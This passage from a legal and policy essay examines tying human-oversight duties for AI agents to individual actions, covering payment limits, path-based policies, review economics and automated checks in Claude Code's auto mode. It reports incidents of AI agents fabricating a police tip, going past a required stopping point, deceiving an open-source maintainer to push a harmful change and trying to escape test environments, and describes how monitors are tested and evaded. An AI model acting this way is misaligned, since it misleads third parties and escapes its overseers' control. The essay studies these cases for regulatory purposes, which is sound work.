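It is harder to decide whose payments to count together. A limit for each payee fails if one supplier has several accounts under slightly different names, and Kurady and colleagues admit that their detection method has this weakness. A limit for each agent fails if the firm runs many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested this by holding the tolerated loss constant and increasing the number of agents. Separate limits were safe with ten agents, but exposure reached 2.4 times the tolerated loss with fifty agents and 48 times with a thousand. With a budget shared by all the agents, exposure stayed at about half the tolerated loss throughout. In the same tests, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces and got all of it past the separate limits, but only $459,000 past the shared budget.

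The best legal rule would probably apply the approval limit to the total that the firm's agents pay within a period, with a lower limit for each payee. It could also treat linked payments as one, as existing rules against structuring (dividing transactions to stay below a reporting threshold) already do. The same approach works for deletions if the law counts records, and for messages if it counts recipients.

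A total also has to be up to date when the agent acts. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a company requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of past losses. The software checks the total when it is $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check, and the applicant gets an automatic quote. A law should therefore apply its threshold to the final form of the action, immediately before the action takes effect.

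### Steps that do harm only together

Cumulative limits help when the steps are of the same kind, so that software can add them up, but not when the steps differ, as in a data leak where an agent reads a customer database and then emails somebody outside the firm.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* offers a formal way to deal with this. It calls the steps an agent has taken so far its path, and defines a policy as a function:

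π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each step. s\* is the proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result, which software calculates before the action goes ahead, is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

Ordinary access controls use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they can allow or block the office agent's use of email but can't take into account what it has just read. When the next action would send data outside the firm, one policy in the paper calculates a score by dividing the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has accessed by the maximum rating. Suppose the firm rates its customer archive at 4 out of 5 and its price list at 1. An email to a consultant then scores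 0.8 if the agent has read the archive and 0.2 if it has read only the price list. The firm chooses the scores at which the software allows an action, pauses for approval or ends the task.

The shared record matters when several agents are involved. A bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about a pending deal. If an advisory agent that has read about the deal asks a trading agent for help, each agent may be acting within its own permissions, and software can detect the breach only by checking both agents' actions.

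If several policies apply, the paper combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a score of 5%, the combined score is about 40%, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also assumes that violations are independent, which is doubtful when one email triggers several policies. The paper acknowledges that current scores often express how serious a concern is and are not tested probabilities. A statute that required approval "above a 30% risk of violation" would therefore only appear precise.

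One of the paper's sample policies, which blocks a high-risk agent's external action if the path contains no human approval, also has a gap. Read literally, it would let a recruiter's approval of one harmless email satisfy the condition for every email the agent sends during the rest of that task. A law should tie each approval to a particular act, as the payment rules do by making a code specific to an amount and a payee.

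*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments, but Waghmare and Sufi tested a simple rule of this kind. Once an agent has read data, their software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have paused that action in all 29, while the rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have paused it in 18. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. This is encouraging evidence for a few specific combinations, but much weaker evidence for path rules in general.

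A legislature could name such combinations, for example reading customer records and then sending a message outside the firm. It could not usefully prohibit "harmful sequences", because no software could apply those words. Requiring policies to be deterministic, as the paper does, would also help, because the same facts would always give the same result and an authority could repeat the calculation after an incident.

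The facts that trigger approval should not depend on the agent's own judgement. In another insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a person must review any application with three or more problems. The software first finds four. Later steps merge two addresses, remove a duplicate claim and dismiss a small discrepancy, leaving one problem. Each step was authorised to make its change, but none was authorised to waive the review, and the application still goes through without one.

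### Four levels of detail

The same kind of action can deserve different treatment on different days. Nannini and colleagues suggest organising an agent's work into four levels: domain, process, decision type and action instance. For the supplier's invoice, the domain is finance, the process is paying bills, the decision type is releasing a payment to a supplier, and the action instance is this €40,000 payment on this morning.

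Each level inherits the properties of the one above, such as the laws that apply, the risk profile and the people responsible, unless the firm sets something different at the lower level. For example, if the firm sets a rule at the decision-type level that a manager must approve all supplier payments above €10,000, the rule applies automatically to every such payment, and nobody has to classify each one from scratch.

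The software combines these inherited properties with live data, such as the model's confidence, signs that the incoming data have changed, and the characteristics of the person affected. In the paper's example, a credit score close to the cut-off for a loan needs closer oversight because an error is more likely to change the result. For the office agent, a €2,000 invoice could need approval if the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, while a €12,000 invoice that matches the last eleven might need only a notice. Nannini and colleagues criticise the rule that "all financial actions require approval" because it treats a routine small payment like a large one that may breach sanctions.

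They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be set for each action in this way, and that no existing infrastructure fully does so. This reads a lot into Article 14, which matches oversight to the risks of the system, but the scheme is attractive as a design for a future law. A legislature could regulate decision types, which are few enough to list, and leave individual instances to software.

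A law should let live data raise the level of oversight more easily than lower it. An agent may be highly confident about an invoice it has misread, and that confidence may come from instructions an outsider planted in a document. A law could set a minimum level of oversight for each type of decision and let a firm go below it only on the basis of facts the agent cannot influence, such as the bank's own record of earlier payments.

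### When a review is worth its cost

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, q the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review prevents a share q of that loss, so it pays when:

q × p × L > c

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, and a review takes a few minutes of an employee's time, or €3.

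| Payment (L) | Chance of catching an error (q) | Expected saving (q × p × L) | Cost (c) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 0.9 | €36.00 | €3 | Yes |
| €8,000 | 0.9 | €7.20 | €3 | Yes |
| €40,000 | 0.05 | €2.00 | €3 | No |
| €8,000 | 0.3 | €2.40 | €3 | No |

With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, reviews are worth their cost for payments above about €3,300. With one who catches 30%, they are worth it only above €10,000. The catch rate q depends partly on what the reviewer sees. In a third example from Kurady and colleagues, an underwriter carefully reads a file, but earlier summaries have removed four of the five facts that mattered. The catch rate also depends on how many requests the reviewer gets, so lowering the threshold can worsen the review of the largest payments. Measured catch rates are therefore important in choosing a threshold.

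Reversibility affects L. If losing the archive would cost €100,000, the same 90% reviewer saves an expected €90. If a backup reduces the loss to €100 of work, the expected saving falls to nine cents and the review is not worth doing. Grouping actions can lower the cost of review. A reviewer who sees the five €8,000 payments on one screen can save the same €36 for €3 instead of €15, if the reviewer is as careful with five as with one.

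In this rule, c should also include delay and the correct actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses. The rule also relies on averages, so a small firm that could not survive a €40,000 loss should review sooner than the rule implies. Some actions cannot wait for review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that approving each action is impossible if a competent person needs longer to review it than the situation allows.

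*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule that joins the criteria with "or" instead of multiplying them. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. This requires approval for trivial emails as well as serious deletions. But a list and a spending limit are easy to check, whereas a firm could choose estimates of p and q to suit itself. A law would do better to fix lists and amounts, and regulators could use the multiplied rule when setting them.

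The result also depends on whose loss counts. A firm already has good reason to check a €40,000 payment, because it bears the loss if the payment is a mistake. Mistakenly rejecting an applicant costs the firm very little, so a €3 review may never be worth the money to the firm, even if the applicant loses a year's salary. The case for a legal duty is strongest when most of L falls on someone other than the firm paying for the review.

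## Arguments for and against tying oversight to actions

Even if a legislature can define the actions it cares about, it must still decide whether to attach oversight duties to them or keep classifying systems, as the AI Act does. There are good arguments for both approaches.

### The case for actions

The argument for an action-based trigger has three premises:

1. An AI agent does harm through its actions.
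2. One agent's actions differ enormously in what is at stake.
3. A class that depends on intended purpose is the same for all of those actions.

If all three claims are true, a duty that depends on the system's class will either cover the trivial summary as well as the rejection email, or miss the deletion of the archive as well as the summary. The duty should therefore depend on the action.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since Anthropic classified fewer than one in a hundred of its customers' tool calls as irreversible. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, gives the fullest defence of the third. It criticises the AI Act as "artifact-centric" because the Act attaches duties to a model or system as if the risks were fixed inside it. An agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can use and what permissions it has, and all of these can change after the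 sale. If the 80-person firm connects its agent to the company bank account in March, the agent becomes much more dangerous that day, but its class stays the same.

Gardhouse and her co-authors want regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and at the law that already governs them, such as contract law and financial regulation. They do not propose an action-based trigger. They also consider laws in California and New York that base heightened duties on characteristics of the developer, but these cover only large developers and may miss dangerous agents from smaller companies. A duty that began when an agent received permission to make payments would fall between a system-based and an action-based trigger. It would be easy to check, but it would treat an agent that pays one €40 bill a year the same as one that pays €40,000 bills every hour.

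Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should move to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. They expect companies to use many narrow agents, because these are cheaper to build and test and easier to reuse. Classification by purpose suits a narrow agent fairly well, but several harmless agents can do a dangerous job together. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, orchestration software splits a task into steps, picks an agent for each, passes information between them, and can pause for human approval when a step has high stakes or the system has low confidence. A check there can take into account all the agents' previous actions. Such a check works less well when the agents belong to different companies, since no single layer handles every action.

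For contracts, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its operational risk. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Such a list would be an unusually strong action-based trigger, because a person would have to perform each listed act, not just approve it. Many legal systems already have a rule like this for wills, which people cannot make through a representative. For invoices, graded authorisation makes more sense than a ban on delegation.

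### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description of the killer.

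The police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, though a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

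Most lists of high-risk uses would not cover this case, in which an agent filling in forms on random web pages made a statement to the police. Annex III of the AI Act does not list that use, and its law enforcement entries cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either, because the model made no decision about anyone. A rule requiring approval before an agent makes a statement to the police would have covered it.

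However, the case also shows that a list of actions can omit the one that matters. Anthropic's list for the model banned purchases, log-ins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". If an AI company can overlook the crucial act when it writes rules for its own model, a legislature can too. Sending every unlisted action to a person would have closed the gap, but the model would then have had to pause at every search box and newsletter form.

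Fortune also reports that, in a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A longer list would not have prevented this, because the model apparently went past the point where it should have stopped. The limit has to be in software that the model cannot bypass.

### Whether the research exemptions would apply

Suppose a company ran the same test in the EU and the tip went to a Belgian police force. One of the two research exemptions in Article 2 of the AI Act covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Claude Haiku 4.5 would not qualify because it is a commercial product.

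The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) introduced the model in October 2025, nine months before the test. The company could argue that it was testing a different system, made up of the same model inside a task-generating program that it never sold. This is a serious argument because the Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it.

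Anyone claiming the exemption would still have to explain why a live police website does not count as real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that does random tasks on random pages hardly has an intended purpose. The exemption probably does not apply, but a court could disagree.

Whether the exemption applies makes no difference to human oversight, because the agent has no listed use and Article 14 would not apply to it anyway. A law based on actions would need to decide whether to exempt tests. It should not exempt actions that reach outsiders, because a false tip wastes as much police time when it comes from an experiment as when it does not.

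### What classification does better

Some duties have to begin before a system is released. A vendor that tests its ranking software on several thousand past applications may discover that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children. A recruiter who approves one rejection at a time is unlikely to notice this, and needs the vendor's documentation to know what to look for. Supporters of action-based triggers can accept this, since their argument doesn't require abolishing testing.

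Supporters of tying oversight to actions can also argue that a test before release goes out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that much of what regulators receive under the AI Act describes an agent before it reaches the market. That information may be accurate at the time but miss what the agent does later. The Act addresses this with the concept of "substantial modification". *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, says that a provider may have to reassess its system after a change that the first assessment did not foresee, if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose. Bristows considers this especially likely with agents that change after deployment. A vendor can't repeat the whole assessment whenever a customer connects another tool, so some control over individual actions is useful in the meantime.

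A harder objection is that some harms don't come from any single action that a person could be asked to approve. The European think tank interface notes that some harms from agents are systemic and visible only over time or at scale. For example, a recruiter could carefully read 60 rejections based on a biased ranking and find each one defensible.

The same problem occurs in trade. *Regulating AI Agents* opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. The business lost money, even though a manager would have seen no need to approve any single sale in advance. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent gave away a PlayStation 5, which an approval rule could easily have prevented.

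A cap on weekly losses would have helped with the metal cubes but would not help with biased ranking, which somebody has to detect by comparing results across groups of applicants. That is monitoring of a system rather than oversight of actions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt warns that monitoring may also be ineffective when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. The objection therefore succeeds. The first premise is true of payments and deletions but only partly true of discrimination, and testing before release remains necessary.

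### Knowing the duty in advance

Firms also need to know their duties before they buy software and train staff, which a class makes possible in theory. But *Regulating AI Agents* cites an expert-led study from 2023 in which nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI could not be conclusively classified. The share may be lower now, because the study came before the Act's final text and the Commission's draft guidelines. The paper gives two examples that are still unclear. An agent that trains a company's employees might or might not count as education. An agent that analyses leases might start evaluating evidence for a court once a lease ends up in litigation.

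Even the office agent's risk class is disputed. The Commission's draft guidelines would probably make it high-risk, because the vendor sells it for all kinds of office work. Hacker and Holweg believe that the provider must specifically aim the system at a high-risk use for it to qualify. They rely on Article 25(1)(c), under which a general-purpose system becomes high-risk when somebody changes its purpose. They argue that this rule would be redundant if every such system were already high-risk. The Commission could reply that the rule would still apply where a provider had properly excluded high-risk uses. The vendor cannot be sure of its duties until a court decides.

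A European bank can be certain that a transfer of €501 is too large for the low-risk exemption from authentication. But a vaguer rule about actions could easily be less clear than Annex III, so the need for certainty supports careful drafting more than it supports either trigger.

### Firms that grade their own actions

A firm that labels its own actions may understate their risk, even without bad intent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. It adds that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed entire programming languages, which is much the same in practice. These users wanted fewer interruptions, and a firm subject to an approval law would want the same.

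Supporters of action-based oversight usually reply that AI providers also classify their own systems. They do, but an authority can find each exempted system in the EU database, and nobody could register a thousand action labels a day. Authorities would have to inspect samples of the records instead, and few have staff to spare. The EU's AI Office, which mainly supervises general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025.

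A legislature can better answer the objection about self-grading by taking much of the grading away from the firm. It can set the threshold itself, as payment law does, and leave the check to someone else, such as the bank. Where it can do neither, it should be cautious about relying on action tiers, because firms would be grading their own actions.

The AI Act already uses different triggers for different duties. Hacker and Holweg point out that its ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, which has narrow exceptions, depends only on how the system is used, not on what the provider intended. Under Article 50(4), a company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility. A company whose agent compiles news and emails it to the public without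 human review would have to add the label. Article 50(4) requires disclosure rather than supervision, but publication triggers the duty and human review can remove it. The legislature could similarly base testing and documentation duties on a system's class, and approval requirements on its actions.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

Action-tiered approval is worthwhile only if approvers can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The largest direct test of this comes from Anthropic, which announced on 7 August 2026 that Claude Code would no longer ask for approval of each action by default on most individual and team plans.

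In the new "auto mode", a separate automatic check examines every tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

The check also uses facts that are not in the command. Before an upload of code, it determines whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that would be routine if the destination were private can be a leak if it is public. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it looks at what the user would lose. The check is designed never to allow some actions, such as sending company secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

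To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap follows from the published figures:

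| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester to the automatic check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed.

The experiment has important limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and the test used one obviously dangerous command, which is not much like a subtly wrong invoice. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without stopping.

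Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, but most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

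If one payment in a thousand is wrong and each review costs €3, as in the earlier figures, a 13.6% catch rate makes review worthwhile only for payments above about €22,000.

### Why one reviewer succeeded

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful action by an AI agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. One model tried to get a harmful change into a software project unrelated to the test and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

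The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American. CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) still called the incident serious and said it matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models unsupervised on long tasks.

One refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's experiment. But the maintainer's position was very different from the testers'. The request came from a stranger, and the maintainer would have had to live with the consequences of accepting it. Judging proposed changes is also a normal part of a maintainer's job, whereas the approval requests interrupted the testers while they were working on something else.

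The institute's controls did not prevent the attempt, which the institute discovered by monitoring network traffic. The maintainer protected the software despite having no role in overseeing the agent, much as a bank protects an account whatever the payer's agent does. Laws that make the agent's user the approver may therefore give that role to the wrong person in some cases. When an agent is about to change someone else's records, whoever looks after those records may be the better approver.

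### Few requests or many

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence against asking people to approve everything. It also suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

What people are asked to approve also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch mistakes, but it does suggest that they read plans and think about them. Users cannot catch a wrong detail by approving a plan, so a sensible compromise would be to ask them to approve a complete transaction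 and to describe its effect in plain words, for example "This will permanently delete the only copy of 4,000 customer records."

Sending reviewers few requests also has a drawback, because software has to choose which ones they see. If it lets a dangerous action through, nobody reviews it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11%). A firm would have to choose between that 11% and a tired reviewer's 95%, which is easy for most commands. For the most serious ones, it can use both the automatic check and a human reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

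A law could require firms to measure how often their reviewers catch errors, instead of assuming that the reviewers are effective. Each firm could do this by planting errors, as AESIA suggests. If approvers at the 80-person firm caught only one planted error in seven, an authority could reasonably conclude that their approval was a formality and require the firm to send them fewer requests, give them better information or use a different control.

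### Whether an automatic check could count as human oversight

Under current law, an automatic check alone generally doesn't count as human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to oversight by natural persons. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, having a second program review a rejection email doesn't make the decision any less automated. California's rule on insurance denials requires a clinician, however accurate the software is.

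A check can still bring in a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such design, which the company uses for its own tests. When a model seems to be trying to escape the test environment, software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The person then has time to decide what to do next, because the action has not taken effect. Auto mode in Claude Code provides less human oversight, since Claude may find another route after a block without involving the user.

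EU payment law goes further and lets software replace the payer's approval for some small payments if the bank keeps fraud below a fixed rate. A legislature could do the same for AI agents, but whether it should depends on the purpose of the oversight. If that purpose is only to prevent loss, it would be perverse to require a human click that catches 13.6% of dangerous actions and disregard an automated check that catches 89%. This is a strong argument for accepting automated checks in the supplier payment and deletion cases.

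This argument is weaker in the case of the rejected applicant, who may want more than a low error rate. A person can listen to an explanation that the software would not have taken into account, and can be held accountable for the decision. A more accurate check doesn't provide either. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the customer whose account the agent closed.

A law that accepts automatic checks should not rely on the vendor's figures alone, especially when the same company sells both the agent and the check. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo retested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, and the overall miss rate fell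 from 12% to 7%. A regulator could require a similar independent test before letting software replace a person, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.
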